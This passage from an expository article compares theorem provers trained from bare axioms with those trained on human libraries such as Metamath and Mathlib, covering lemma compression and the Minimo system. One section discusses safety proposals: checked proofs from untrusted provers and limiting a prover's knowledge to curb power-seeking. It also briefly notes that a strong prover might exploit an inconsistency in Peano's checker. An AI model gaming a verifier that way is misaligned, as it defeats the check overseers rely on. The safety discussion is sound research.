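# Theorem provers trained from axioms alone, and what they show about the need for human mathematical libraries

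## What a library contains and what it means to start without one

An automated theorem prover is a computer program that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. Most AI provers learn to do this from material that people wrote. Much of that material is in libraries, which are organised collections of definitions and results with their proofs. Two often-cited libraries are Mathlib, for a system called Lean, and set.mm, for a system called Metamath. Provers that learn from such libraries have usually also been trained on a great deal of ordinary text.

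A few research groups have trained theorem provers without a human library. They give a program the axioms of some branch of mathematics and the rules for reasoning from them, and leave it to make up statements, try to prove them and learn from the attempts. Mathematicians took centuries to settle on the definitions and results in human libraries, and it is not obvious whether a capable prover needs them or could manage with ones it develops itself. How far these programs get is evidence on that question.

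### Formal proofs and the programs that check them

A formal proof includes every step, even those that proofs in journals leave for trained readers to fill in. Each line is a string of symbols that either is an axiom, which the system accepts without proof, or follows from earlier lines by one of a small number of rules. The rules depend only on the shapes of the strings, so a program can apply them without understanding what the symbols mean. Such a program, called a proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules. People usually write formal proofs in a proof assistant such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle. Asterisk's *Automating Math* describes a proof assistant as a programming language for proofs.

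A proof checker can do very little and still work, as Metamath's does. Its only operation is substitution. It takes an earlier result, replaces the variables with particular expressions, and compares the outcome with the line in question. For example, one step in Metamath's proof that 2 + 2 = 4 gets from "2 = (1 + 1)" to "(2 + 2) = (2 + (1 + 1))". The step cites an earlier theorem that lets one replace a term with an equal term inside a larger expression, and the proof lists what to substitute for each variable. The checker makes the substitutions and compares two strings. Whoever wrote the proof had to find the right theorem and substitutions, by what Metamath's introduction calls "intelligent guesses", because the checker does not search for them.

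Finding a proof is very different from checking one. Some programs can recheck the tens of thousands of proofs in the largest Metamath database within seconds, but the database took many contributors decades to write.

### A implies A, from the axioms

The statement A→A, read "A implies A", is about as obvious as a statement can be. Proving it from axioms takes some work. Two axioms are enough:

- Axiom 1: A→(B→A). If A holds, then A still holds given any B.
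- Axiom 2: (A→(B→C))→((A→B)→(A→C)). If A leads to "B implies C", and A also leads to B, then A leads to C.

The letters stand for any statements, so one may replace B with A→A, for example, as long as one replaces every B. The only rule is modus ponens, which lets one conclude Y from X and X→Y. Here is the whole proof.

| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A→(A→A) | Axiom 1, with A for B |
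| 2 | A→((A→A)→A) | Axiom 1, with A→A for B |
| 3 | (A→((A→A)→A))→((A→(A→A))→(A→A)) | Axiom 2, with A→A for B and A for C |
| 4 | (A→(A→A))→(A→A) | Modus ponens on lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A→A | Modus ponens on lines 1 and 4 |

Metamath's *Theorem idALT* matches this proof line for line, and several logic textbooks print it too. Students tend to find it maddening, because nothing in the goal suggests line 3. The goal contains the letter A twice, and line 3 contains it nine times. A program that starts from the axioms alone has to stumble on this longer formula by itself before it can reach the shorter goal.

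*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) represents proofs of this kind as sequences of moves that a program can learn to choose. The program keeps a stack of formulas. One kind of move puts an axiom on top of the stack. The other applies modus ponens to the top two formulas and replaces them with the conclusion. The proof of A→A takes five moves: axiom 1, axiom 1, axiom 2, modus ponens, modus ponens. The program doesn't have to choose what to substitute for B and C, because a standard procedure called unification finds the most general substitution that makes the formulas match.

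Suppose the goal is to prove B→(A→A). A proof from the axioms by this route takes the five moves above, then axiom 1 again, then modus ponens, for a total of seven. If the program has stored A→A and can put it on the pile in one move, the proof takes three moves. Metamath's *Theorem idd* proves it in two lines, because Metamath has also stored the inference that puts an extra condition in front of something already proved.

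Saving four moves shrinks the search considerably, because the number of possible sequences multiplies with each move. The system that Ota and colleagues use has a third axiom, for negation, which makes four possible moves at each point. Seven moves in a row then allow 4⁷, or 16,384, sequences, fewer if illegal ones are excluded. With A→A as a fifth move, the proof takes three moves, and there are only 5³, or 125, sequences of that length. The benefit depends on which theorems are stored, though. The program that Ota and colleagues trained ended up with 38 stored theorems and so 42 possible moves, which allow 42³, or 74,088, sequences of three. For this goal, a blind searcher would be worse off with that store than with none. Stored results help when they are few and well chosen, or when the searcher has learned which ones to try.

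### What a library adds

A lemma is a result, such as A→A, that has been proved and kept so that later proofs can cite it. Metamath keeps the five-line proof of A→A for demonstration and asks contributors to cite a different entry for the same fact. Metamath also has a separate library for intuitionistic logic, a stricter logic that does not assume every statement is either true or false. In that library, *Theorem id* proves A→A in three lines, using an earlier lemma. It then lists several hundred later theorems that use the result, including the binomial theorem.

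Definitions save space in a similar way, in both statements and proofs. The logic that Ota and colleagues use has just two basic symbols, → (implies) and ⊥ (falsity). "Not A" is short for A→⊥, and "A and B" is short for (A→(B→⊥))→⊥. "A if and only if B" is short for "A implies B, and B implies A", which expands to ((A→B)→((B→A)→⊥))→⊥, so each letter appears twice. If B is itself an "if and only if" statement, the letters inside it appear four times. With ten such statements nested, the innermost letters appear 1,024 times.

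A library holds definitions, lemmas and checked proofs, ordered so that each can build on what came before. Metamath's set.mm has over 26,000 proofs in its main sections, and over 41,000 counting the annexes where contributors develop further topics. A library also reflects many human decisions that no checker can assess, including which results to name, how general to make them, and which concepts to define.

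In principle, none of this adds anything to the axioms. One can turn any proof that uses the library into a very long proof from the axioms by expanding every definition into basic symbols and replacing every cited lemma with its own proof. So a library only affects which proofs someone can find and write down with limited effort.

### How much a prover receives from people

Every prover starts with at least a logic, axioms and a checker that people chose, and these choices affect how hard a theorem is to prove. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system that sets and solves its own problems and was trained from random initial weights. Minimo's rules are richer than the two axioms above. To prove "A implies B", it may assume A and then look for B. Proving A→A, which took five lines from the two axioms, is then nearly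 immediate, because the assumption is already the goal.

People can also supply hints on how to use the axioms. The files that define Minimo's mathematics mark certain rules "backward" and others "forward". The rule that builds "P and Q" out of P and Q is marked backward, so the program tries it only when the goal is "P and Q". Without this restriction, the program could go on joining known facts together forever. The rule that extracts P from "P and Q" is marked forward, so the program applies it to facts it already has. These marks came from people who knew how proofs in logic usually go.

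Human definitions and problem statements give a learner more help. Poesia and colleagues cite two earlier systems, TacticZero and rlCoP, that learned to prove theorems by trial and error, without human proofs, but practised on problems people had written. People had thus already chosen which parts of mathematics were worth the systems' time. Human proofs add worked solutions, but relatively few are formalized. Poesia and colleagues put the ProofPile, which collects libraries from five proof assistants, at about 500 megabytes of formal proofs, compared with terabytes of Python code on GitHub. Natural-language training adds textbooks, papers, forum discussions and other text from the internet, and most provers built on large language models begin with it.

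A bare-axiom prover starts with axioms, rules of inference and sometimes hints, but no library, proofs, training problems or natural-language text. Ota and colleagues worked under almost exactly this condition, using human-written problems only to test the finished system. A library-trained prover learns from human formal proofs, usually in addition to general text. Some systems fit neither description. AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems, trained entirely on synthetic problems and solutions, but its developers built a specialized geometry solver to help generate them, so human knowledge still entered through that program.

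### Why take the library away

One reason to train a prover without a library is scientific. If a prover has trained on textbooks and Mathlib, its success is little evidence of what mathematics itself demands, because nobody can tell which of its abilities came from the rules and which from the texts. Poesia and colleagues take their inspiration from AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. They also note that mathematics differs from a board game, which has a fixed starting position and rules that determine who won. The rules of mathematics determine whether a proof is correct, but not which statements to try to prove. A prover trained from axioms alone needs another way to judge what is worth proving, and that may be the hardest thing to do without a library.

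There is also a practical reason to start without a library: many fields have no formal library, and a new field cannot have one. Poesia and colleagues note that programs which learned to generate conjectures from human theorem statements do not readily carry over to new domains, and they hope that a method that needs only axioms could explore both known and unknown mathematics. Such a method would be useful for verifying software and hardware, because a new design often introduces its own concepts.

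The remaining reason is safety, and it rests on two arguments that people easily run together.

### Checked proofs from untrusted provers

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to judge AI systems by mathematical guarantees instead of tests alone. Their scheme needs a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a guarantee, ideally a proof, that the system or its output meets the specification. The scheme applies however the AI system was made, and a proof holds even if nobody can interpret the system. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro assign the search for the proof to a powerful AI. People need to understand only the specification and the checker, which may take no more than a few hundred lines of code.

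This is a good argument for formal proof, but it gives no reason to remove the library. A correct proof is equally correct whether the prover was trained on the whole internet or given only three axioms. If anything, the argument makes a prover's training matter less.

The guarantee is only as good as the model of the world and the specification, and a prover that starts with only logic cannot help much with either. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) adds that no fixed formal system can certify every acceptable behaviour once the behaviours become complex enough, where complexity means roughly the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. The paper recommends that each case carry its own proof for a checker to test, so that the checker does not have to work out in advance which cases are safe. Some safe behaviour would still remain uncertified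 because the chosen axioms allow no proof of it, though a cautious operator might accept that.

Interest in the general programme has lasted. The British research agency ARIA published Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, as the outline of one of its first research areas. In August 2026, ARIA merged that area into another, called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

### Provers that know nothing about people

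The argument for removing human material is that a prover would then know less about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI agent that interacts only with a formal theorem prover and can only add to a library of formal facts. They argue that this limits the agent's potential for seeking power, because it takes no action that would meaningfully affect the real world and knows little about it. Yet their agent does train on natural-language mathematics and computer science, and one route they sketch to an expert-level reasoner begins by processing all of the literature in both fields, which includes authors' names, acknowledgements and worked examples about people. Training a prover from axioms alone would restrict its knowledge of the world much further.

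In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposed separating the ability to learn from the knowledge learned, and then controlling what knowledge goes in, a practice he calls "knowledge metering". The products would be powerful but narrow specialists, including superintelligent theorem provers. The argument depends on the distinction between what a system can infer and what it has to be told. However intelligent a system is, it cannot work out the vocabulary of Chinese, the facts of history and biology, or the mass of the electron without some information about them. Mathematics is unusual because a learner can get a long way with almost no information about the actual world. A learner given the axiom A→(B→A), for example, could not infer from it that human beings exist.

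Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for pessimism about AI risk, has found a version of this attractive. In remarks that *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* reproduces, he imagines a fairly shallow system that learns a huge number of proof patterns through self-play and uses memory and search to compensate for its lack of depth. On this view, it might be much easier to build a superhuman prover of formal theorems that is not an agent with its own aims. Yudkowsky does not claim to know how to build such a system safely, and would want it only if machine-readable proofs, with no explanation to humans, were enough to avert catastrophe. Another difficulty is that human mathematics also involves many goals, since people set themselves smaller theorems to prove on the way to larger ones. This difficulty applies especially to provers trained from axioms alone, because many of them learn by choosing their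 own goals.

The argument from ignorance also weakens once people use the prover. A request to verify an aircraft's control software carries information about aircraft. Drexler suggested restarting the system from a saved state so that it would not carry such information from one task to the next. He also allowed a looser policy, under which a system could accumulate results in a standard form such as mathematical theorems. The prover's own library fits that description, and people could at least inspect it. But he warned that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge what a clever system might infer from samples of ordinary knowledge about the world. Ignorance of people also does not by itself secure the computer on which the prover runs.

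The safety case is strongest for a prover that stays within pure mathematics, but such a prover is also the least useful for safety. Experiments would have to show how much a prover's ignorance reduces its ability.

### Two hypotheses and the experiment that would separate them

If a prover trained on a human library solves far more problems than one trained from axioms alone, two explanations could fit. Provers may need stored definitions and lemmas, whether people or machines made them, because a program that goes back to the axioms for every proof will not get far. Or they may need definitions and lemmas made by people, because these help in ways that a machine-made store of the same size would not.

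Having A→A in the library shortens the proof of B→(A→A) from seven moves to three, whether a logician or a program first proved A→A. Evidence that a library helps is therefore not yet evidence that it must come from humans. The case for a human library rests on selection, since badly chosen results can make search harder and mathematicians have been choosing which results to keep for a long time.

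The ideal test would change only the library and keep the learner's design, random starting weights, axioms, computing budget and test problems the same. It would train the learner once with no library, once with a library that the learner builds from its own proofs, and once with a human library. A fourth run, with the same number of true statements drawn at random, would show whether selection matters. If the self-built library did as well as the human one, and both did much better than none, then provers would need stored results but not human ones. If the self-built library did no better than the random one, the case for human structure would look strong.

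Ota and colleagues gave several of OpenAI's GPT models 30 logic problems, first with the axioms alone and then with theorems that their program had discovered. The success rate rose for GPT-4o and the GPT-5 versions. The models were the same in both conditions, so the added theorems caused the improvement. But the experiment didn't test a human-chosen set of lemmas for comparison, and the models had already learned from vast amounts of human text, so they had much more than the axioms to draw on even in the first condition.

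A library gives a prover examples to learn from and results to cite, and a full comparison of provers with and without a human library would need to supply these separately to show which one helped. It is also unclear how to count the work of building a library. A prover that builds its own uses part of its computing budget to do so, while the centuries of work behind the human library are not counted. The choice of test problems could also bias the comparison. The 30 that Ota and colleagues used come from Stephen Kleene's 1952 logic textbook, and a human library is likely to contain such statements already, or similar ones, which would favour the prover that has it. Machine-generated problems would favour the prover that starts without it, so a fair test would need some of each.

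## How much lemmas and definitions shorten proofs

Storing a single lemma such as A→A saves only a few steps, but the savings multiply when lemmas use other lemmas. Replacing every lemma with its proof can turn the proof of a fairly elementary theorem into one with more steps than any computer could check. Logicians have worked out how large these savings can get, and researchers have recently measured them in the Metamath and Lean libraries.

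### Proofs as trees and proofs with shared parts

Suppose a property holds for 0, and whenever it holds for a number, it also holds for the next. Applying this rule one number at a time proves that the property holds for 1,024 in 1,024 steps. A shorter proof starts with a lemma: if the property holds for any number y, it also holds for y + 2. We prove this by applying the rule twice. Applying the lemma twice proves a second lemma for y + 4, applying that one twice proves a third for y + 8, and so on up to the tenth, for y + 1,024. Applying the tenth lemma to 0 finishes the proof.

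If a proof can't cite lemmas, it must repeat a lemma's proof each time it applies the lemma, and each copy contains two smaller copies. The proof is then a tree, in which every step supports exactly one later step. If later steps can share an earlier one, each lemma takes only one step. The table counts one step each time two results are combined.

| Lemma | Steps with sharing | Steps as a tree |
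|---|---|---|
| from y to y + 2 | 1 | 1 |
| from y to y + 4 | 2 | 3 |
| from y to y + 8 | 3 | 7 |
| from y to y + 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 |
| from y to y + 2⁷⁵ | 75 | about 3.8 × 10²² |

Reusing subproofs can greatly shorten proofs in ordinary mathematics. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures* (Wernhard, 2026) gives an example from Metamath, the theorem peano3, which states that zero is not the successor of any natural number. Its proof has 2.53 × 10²² steps when written out as a tree, but only 3,647 when each distinct subproof is counted once. A computer that checked a billion steps a second would need about 800,000 years for the tree and a few millionths of a second for the shared version.

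By Metamath's standards, peano3 is a small case. In *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms*, Wernhard and Zombori (2025) analysed the core of set.mm, which contains 27,233 theorems. The median proof size is 12 as written in set.mm and about 3 × 10⁵⁴ when fully expanded. The largest expanded proof has a size of 5 × 10¹⁸⁸.

These figures describe particular proofs, and a shorter tree may exist for the same theorem. Proof theorists have shown that in ordinary axiom systems for propositional logic, one can always rewrite a shared proof as a tree whose length is at most some fixed power of the original length. The tree carries along one growing statement, "L1 and L2 and L3 and so on", that contains everything proved so far. The prover still has to find the lemmas and keep them, but it now stores them inside this statement.

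### Proofs without intermediate statements

A prover could also do without lemmas in a stricter sense, by using only statements that are already part of the goal. In 1935 the logician Gerhard Gentzen published a system of rules in which a single rule, called cut, handles lemmas. If one proof derives A from some assumptions, and another derives the goal from those assumptions plus A, then cut lets one conclude the goal from the assumptions alone. Gentzen proved that every statement that has a proof with cuts also has one without them.

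This seems to help automated provers. Girlando and Marin (2023) explain in *Introduction to Proof Theory* that a cut-free proof contains only parts of the statement it proves, so a program searching for one can take the goal apart and never has to invent a formula. In the axiomatic proof of A→A, by contrast, the searcher had to come up with a line much longer than the goal.

Removing cuts usually simplifies a proof's structure but makes the proof much larger. Carbone describes the larger proof as consisting largely of copies of the same subproofs. In the late 1970s, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed that the size can grow faster than any fixed number of nested exponentials. The growth follows a tower of 2s: 2, 2² = 4, 2⁴ = 16, 2¹⁶ = 65,536, and then 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has almost 20,000 digits.

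Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, found almost exactly how high the tower must be. Let d be the depth of the most complex lemma, meaning the number of nested layers of "and", "implies", "for all" and similar expressions. Known methods can remove the cuts and give a proof no larger than a tower of d + 1 twos with the height of the original proof on top. Buss proved that some proofs must grow to a tower of height d, minus a small constant, when the cuts are removed. Each extra layer of nesting in the lemmas can therefore make a proof exponentially shorter again.

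The argument uses the same climb from 0 as before, with a property I that passes from each number to the next. A cut-free proof that I holds of some large number N must include the step from n to n + 1 separately for every n below N. If it left out the step from 500 to 501, for example, every step it did use would also be correct for a property that holds only up to 500. That property does not hold of N, so the proof would be invalid.

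With cuts, one can define a new property, I₁, which holds of x if, whenever I holds of a number y, it also holds of y + 2ˣ. I₁ holds of 0, and it passes from each number to the next because adding 2ˣ twice is the same as adding 2ˣ⁺¹. The same construction applied to I₁ therefore gives I₂, and so on. If I₁ holds of x, then I holds of 2ˣ, and every further layer adds another exponential. The height of the proof with lemmas grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

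*Explosion and Cut Required* (Heck, 2022) quotes and answers a message in which the logician Harvey Friedman gives a specific example. A mathematician would need perhaps ten pages to prove that induction holds up to a tower of eight 2s, but a cut-free proof would not fit in the solar system.

As Heck points out, Boolos (1984) had already made a version of this argument in *Don't eliminate cut*. Boolos compared natural deduction, in which one can prove a lemma and use it later, with the method of trees, a cut-free system that some logic textbooks teach. The two prove the same statements of first-order logic, but Boolos complained that in cut-free systems "sustained ordinary reasoning cannot be carried on", because people cannot appeal to what they have already established. So what a system can prove in principle is a poor test of whether people can use it.

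A stronger logic can also shorten proofs. Boolos later gave an example, a short argument about a fast-growing function. In standard first-order natural deduction, even with lemmas, any proof needs more symbols than the value of an exponential tower of sixty-four 2s. In second-order logic, which also allows statements about all sets of numbers, the proof takes less than a page. Heck suggests that if shorter proofs are a reason to want lemmas, they are also a reason to want the stronger logic. People still choose which logic a bare-axiom prover uses.

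The lower bounds concern provers that can only break a goal into its parts, so they do not apply directly to a prover that has axioms and modus ponens. Modus ponens lets a proof go through statements that are not part of the goal, which means such a prover can use lemmas from the start. The bounds also come from examples that logicians designed to be extreme, and Friedman described finding a comparable blow-up in familiar mathematics as an open problem. The counts from set.mm are less extreme, but they come from theorems that people wanted to prove anyway.

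### A model of definitions as names for strings

In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) try to explain why mathematics can be shortened so much. They argue that human mathematics, the part people discover and value, is a tiny fraction of formal mathematics, which includes every valid deduction. In their view, human mathematics differs from the rest in how well nested definitions and lemmas compress it.

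In this model, a deduction is a string of basic symbols, and a definition or lemma is a name for part of such a string. The function f(s) measures how much a set of names helps. It is the largest r such that every string of up to r basic symbols can be written with at most s symbols, including names. Without names, f(s) equals s.

Suppose first that the order of the symbols doesn't matter and there is only one basic symbol, a stroke, so that every string is just a count. Writing 3,482 takes 3,482 strokes. With names for ten, a hundred and a thousand strokes, it takes three thousands, four hundreds, eight tens and two ones, or 17 symbols. About nine more symbols are enough to write numbers ten times as large. If the names stand for powers of two instead, each extra symbol roughly doubles the range of numbers that can be written. Aksenov and colleagues prove that the same exponential gain is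 possible with any number of basic symbols, as long as order doesn't matter. The number of names needed grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

Naming more numbers can shorten expressions further. If every square number has a name, four symbols are enough for any count, because every whole number is the sum of at most four squares. But there are 1,000 squares up to a million, and only six powers of ten from 10 to a million. Since people can only remember so many definitions, Aksenov and colleagues regard the powers of ten as the better model of mathematics.

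When order matters, the gain nearly disappears. Two basic symbols form 21 different strings of length 20 if order doesn't matter, and 1,048,576 if it does. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of names of each length grows no faster than some power of that length, then f(s) is at most a constant times s, because there are too few sequences of s symbols to cover all the longer strings. They also construct a set of names that beats this limit, but it needs names for about one in five of all strings of length 100, which is too many to serve as abbreviations. Aleph, an AI theorem prover, verified these results in Lean.

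### What the model predicts and what Mathlib looks like

Aksenov and colleagues argue that human mathematics behaves like the first case. This may be unexpected, because formal proofs are strings in which order matters, which suggests the second. They measured three properties of each of the roughly 460,000 entries in an October 2025 version of Mathlib. An entry's wrapped length is the number of tokens in its Lean source. Its unwrapped length is the number of basic symbols left after expanding every reference. Its depth is the longest chain of references from the entry down to the basics. The basics include notions from Lean's core library, such as "and" and the natural numbers, so the expansion stops before reaching bare logic.

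The longest entry, a theorem in algebraic geometry, has an unwrapped length of about 10¹⁰⁴. Some very short entries also expand enormously, including one of seven tokens that unwraps to about 10⁴⁸ basic symbols. Across the library, the typical unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level of depth, down to a maximum depth of about 300. But the median length of the entries as written stays between about 50 and 120 tokens at almost every depth.

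| Relationship | Mathlib | Few names, order ignored | Few names, order matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwrapped length and depth | Grows exponentially | Grows exponentially | Almost no nesting, so no trend |
| Wrapped length and depth | Roughly flat | Flat for names, rising for other strings | Almost no nesting, so no trend |
| Unwrapped and wrapped length | Grows exponentially | No trend for names, exponential for other strings | The two are almost equal |

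Aksenov and colleagues conclude that human mathematics grows only polynomially with length, while the space of valid deductions that contains it grows exponentially. On this view, human mathematics is a small fraction of that space, and the fraction shrinks as length increases.

### Does this make human mathematics a thin slice?

The measurements clearly show that Mathlib is deeply nested and that nesting makes it far shorter. It is less clear that they support the rest of the claim, because the same pattern is easy to produce in other ways.

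Suppose N₁ stands for the string "ab", N₂ for N₁N₁, N₃ for N₂N₂, and so on. Order matters in these strings. There are very few names, every definition after the first is two names long, and the unwrapped length doubles at each level, as in Mathlib. This is consistent with the theorem about ordered strings, because the theorem concerns how well names shorten every string, and these names shorten only a special few. Aksenov and colleagues get almost no nesting in the ordered model because they assume names are so sparse among the possible strings that one rarely contains another. Mathematicians deliberately build new definitions from old ones, so that assumption would fail for their definitions whether or not order matters.

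The data also don't allow a direct test of the role of order. The reference graph records how many times each entry cites another but not in what order, so two proofs that use the same lemmas the same number of times look identical even if they combine them differently.

It is also unclear what counts as a name. Aksenov and colleagues treat every entry above the basics as one, but say they do not take this seriously, since many entries are trivial special cases of others. If every entry were a name, then under the model they would all have about the same wrapped length. In Mathlib the wrapped lengths vary, and each extra token of wrapped length goes with an unwrapped length about a third greater. To explain this, Aksenov and colleagues suggest that Mathlib mixes names with ordinary strings. They found little compression when they counted only definitions as names, which suggests that lemmas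 and theorems account for much of the compression. They call finding the right set of names a central open problem.

It would help to compare Mathlib with a library that has the same number of entries, each a valid deduction that a program built at random from earlier ones. If unwrapped length also doubled with depth in that library, the doubling would be a sign of reuse and not of anything specifically human. Selection also matters, because Mathlib contains only proofs that people managed to write down and so would look compressible even if people had no particular preference for compressible mathematics.

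The other half of the claim is that most valid deductions can't be compressed much. Aksenov and colleagues support this with statements of the form "no assignment of true and false satisfies this formula". They argue that for typical long formulas, the shortest proof amounts to checking nearly every assignment, and that no definition could shorten it if P ≠ NP. The conclusion is plausible, but P ≠ NP isn't enough to establish it. Even the stronger assumption that NP ≠ coNP implies only that some of these statements lack short proofs, not that typical ones do.

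So the thin-slice picture is a reasonable conjecture, but Aksenov and colleagues themselves warn that Mathlib is too small and uneven to determine how fast human mathematics grows.

Aksenov and colleagues suggest that an AI exploring formal mathematics could score each entry by the ratio of its unwrapped to its wrapped length, and stay in areas where the ratio is high. Another score divides the length of the proof by the length of the statement, so that short statements with long proofs rank highly. This second score can easily be high even for statements that few people would care about individually. For example, the statement that a system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols can be brief even when k is enormous, but its proof has to be very long. To correct for this, they suggest also giving higher scores to entries that support other valuable entries, using a version of Google's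 method for ranking web pages. They have not yet compared any of these scores with mathematicians' judgments.

### Human lemmas and lemmas found by compression

To test more directly whether human lemmas are special, one can remove them and see what a program puts in their place. Wernhard and Zombori did this for 17 theorems from set.mm, including A→A, Russell's paradox and peano3. They expanded each proof into a tree and gave the trees to a compression program, without the names or statements of the lemmas people had used.

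The program looks for the pair of adjacent steps that occurs most often, gives the pair a name, replaces every occurrence with the name, and repeats. It then removes names that save nothing. Further passes merge duplicates and drop results that are special cases of others. Like many lemmas in set.mm, the patterns it finds can have blanks, which different proofs fill in differently. Sharing only identical subproofs would miss arguments that have the same form but different contents.

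| How the 17 proofs are stored | Entries | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| Trees, with nothing shared | 17 | about 5 × 10²² |
| Identical subproofs shared | 927 | 21,472 |
| Lemmas found by the program | 534 | 3,017 |
| Human lemmas from set.mm | 690 | 2,302 |
| Human lemmas, compressed further by the program | 339 | 1,831 |

The version with the program's lemmas was about 30% larger than the one with human lemmas. But nearly all of the reduction from 5 × 10²² comes from having any shared structure, whether the lemmas are human or machine-made. The program also rediscovered human results. Excluding the 17 theorems themselves, 34% of the formulas in its version are in set.mm.

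The rediscoveries are limited evidence for machine invention, because the trees came from human proofs. If a person had cited a lemma 50 times, the tree contained 50 copies of its proof for the program to find. A program's own proofs of the same theorems might have contained quite different repetitions. The 17 theorems are also mostly elementary, because Wernhard and Zombori had to choose ones that their program could process in under a minute.

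On the larger library, Wernhard and Zombori kept every human theorem and let the program add lemmas one topic at a time. This reduced the total size by 7%, with reductions by topic ranging from 4% for basic algebraic structures to 30% for a small section on set theory. The program added more than 10,000 lemmas, increasing the number of entries by about 40%, and most of the best ones they list simply combine two existing theorems. For this method at least, contributors to set.mm had left fairly little room to reduce the library's size.

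About 12% of the theorems in the core of set.mm are cited by other proofs but make the library larger than it would be without them, and another 10% save nothing, so its contributors were clearly not trying to make it as small as possible. Wernhard and Zombori suggest that some of these theorems exist to break up long proofs.

Reuse is also very uneven. The median theorem has three citations, while the most cited has 63,198. Wernhard and Zombori compared human and machine versions of the supporting lemmas for 3,287 theorems and found the same kind of skew in both, with no clear difference. Uneven reuse is therefore not evidence that a person designed the library.

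### How much of Mathlib's organisation is mathematical

Mathlib shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, mapped 308,129 entries and the 8.4 million dependencies between them. Lean added 74.2% of those dependencies automatically. When someone writes a + 0 = a, for instance, Lean adds references to the entries that define "+" and "0" for the numbers in question. Many of the dependencies therefore reflect how Lean works more than how mathematicians reason.

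People sort Mathlib into folders and naming categories, such as algebra and topology. These two schemes agree fairly well, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They agree much less with the groups that emerge from the links, scoring 0.34, and just over half of all links cross between naming categories. The categories help people find things, but a prover that searched by logical relevance could do without them, so this part of a human library is probably easy to give up.

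The most cited entries differ from those a mathematician would call important. The fact that everything equals itself has 69,580 citations, while the Chinese remainder theorem, a standard result in number theory, is not in the top 100. Aksenov and colleagues anticipate this problem, so their ranking method favours entries with high compression. 44.8% of Mathlib's theorems have no citations within the library. These theorems don't shorten other proofs in Mathlib, though some are final results that people wanted for their own sake and others may serve outside projects.

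Even the basic measurements depend on how one draws the graph. Li and colleagues found a maximum depth of 84, compared with about 300 for Aksenov and colleagues. The two groups used different versions of Mathlib and different tools, and counted different sets of entries. The doubling at each level therefore applies to one way of counting levels. Li and colleagues leave open whether the network's shape comes from mathematics itself or from the way people currently produce it, and suggest comparing Mathlib with the libraries of other proof assistants. People wrote those libraries too, so the comparison could separate the effects of Lean from those of mathematics, but could not separate the effects of human authorship from those of mathematics.

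### Finding lemmas before the proofs exist

The evidence so far supports the view that a prover needs lemmas to prove hard theorems, but very little of it depends on whether people or programs supply them. The lower bounds on cut-free proofs are about which proofs exist, and in Buss's example a program could generate each lemma from the previous one by a fixed procedure. In practice, Wernhard's machine-generated lemmas raised the success rate of Vampire, an established automated prover, from 74% to 94% on a set of theorems in propositional logic.

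Compression programs, though, start from finished proofs, which a bare-axiom prover doesn't have. Wernhard and Zombori's program could find lemmas for peano3 because people had already proved it. A prover that starts from axioms cannot write out 10²² steps and then look for repetition. It has to decide which small results to keep before it knows what they will be useful for, and measurements of finished libraries cannot show how hard that is.

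## A system that sets and solves its own problems from fixed axioms

Minimo, a system built by Poesia and colleagues, keeps none of the results it proves, so it starts every proof from the axioms. Only a small neural network carries over from one problem to the next, and it learns from earlier attempts how to prove statements and which statements to try. Minimo is therefore a fairly clean test of how far a prover can get through practice alone, with no lemmas to cite.

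### Statements as types

*Peano* (Poesia and Goodman, 2022) described a formal language for programs that search for proofs, and Minimo uses a later version of it. Every object in the language has a type. The number 0 has the type "natural number". The function succ takes a natural number and returns the next one, so 2 is written succ(succ(0)). The types rule out nonsense such as applying succ to a statement.

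Statements are types too. "3 ≤ 5" is a type, and an object of that type is a proof that 3 ≤ 5. "5 ≤ 3" is also a type, but if the axioms are sound, no sequence of steps will produce an object of that type. Logicians call a system like this a dependent type theory, because a type can depend on objects such as 3 and 5.

Axioms work like functions. In one of Poesia and Goodman's examples, the axiom that ≤ is transitive has two inputs, one proving that a ≤ b and the other that b ≤ c, and its output proves that a ≤ c. To prove a theorem, one builds an object of the right type, and the checker only has to confirm that each function received arguments of the types it accepts. Equality has three rules of its own: anything equals itself, one can reverse an equation, and if a = b, one can replace an a with a b in something already proved.

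A prover in Lean or Coq usually has infinitely many valid next steps, because a single step can build an object of any size. Programs for those languages typically learn from human proofs which steps are sensible. In Peano, each step can apply only one function, and only to objects that already exist, so the number of possible next steps is finite and a program can list them. To find every use of transitivity, for example, it takes each proof of a statement a ≤ b and looks for a proof of some b ≤ c. A learner with no human proofs to imitate can then pick from the list, at random if necessary.

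As a shortcut, the 2022 version of Peano has a type of all types, which is also an object of that same type. Logicians have known for decades that this leads to a contradiction, called Girard's paradox, from which one can prove anything. Poesia and Goodman considered this harmless for their experiments, and noted that they could fix it with an endless hierarchy of types, as Lean and Coq do. A short search for facts about algebra is very unlikely to run into the paradox, but a much stronger prover, trained to find any proof the checker accepts, might do so.

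### Generating statements that make sense

Minimo's network starts with random weights, so its output is random at first. Poesia and Goodman point out that an untrained program writing formal proofs one character at a time would have virtually no chance of producing a valid one. Restricting it to grammatical text doesn't help enough, because most such text still breaks the type rules. The same is true of statements. For example, "0 + (0 = 0)" is grammatical, but it adds a number to an equation.

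Minimo deals with this by combining two existing techniques. In constrained decoding, a program checks the text as the network writes it and blocks every continuation that could not lead to a valid result. In type-directed synthesis, the program works out the allowed continuations from the type of object that has to come next. In arithmetic, the process might go like this:

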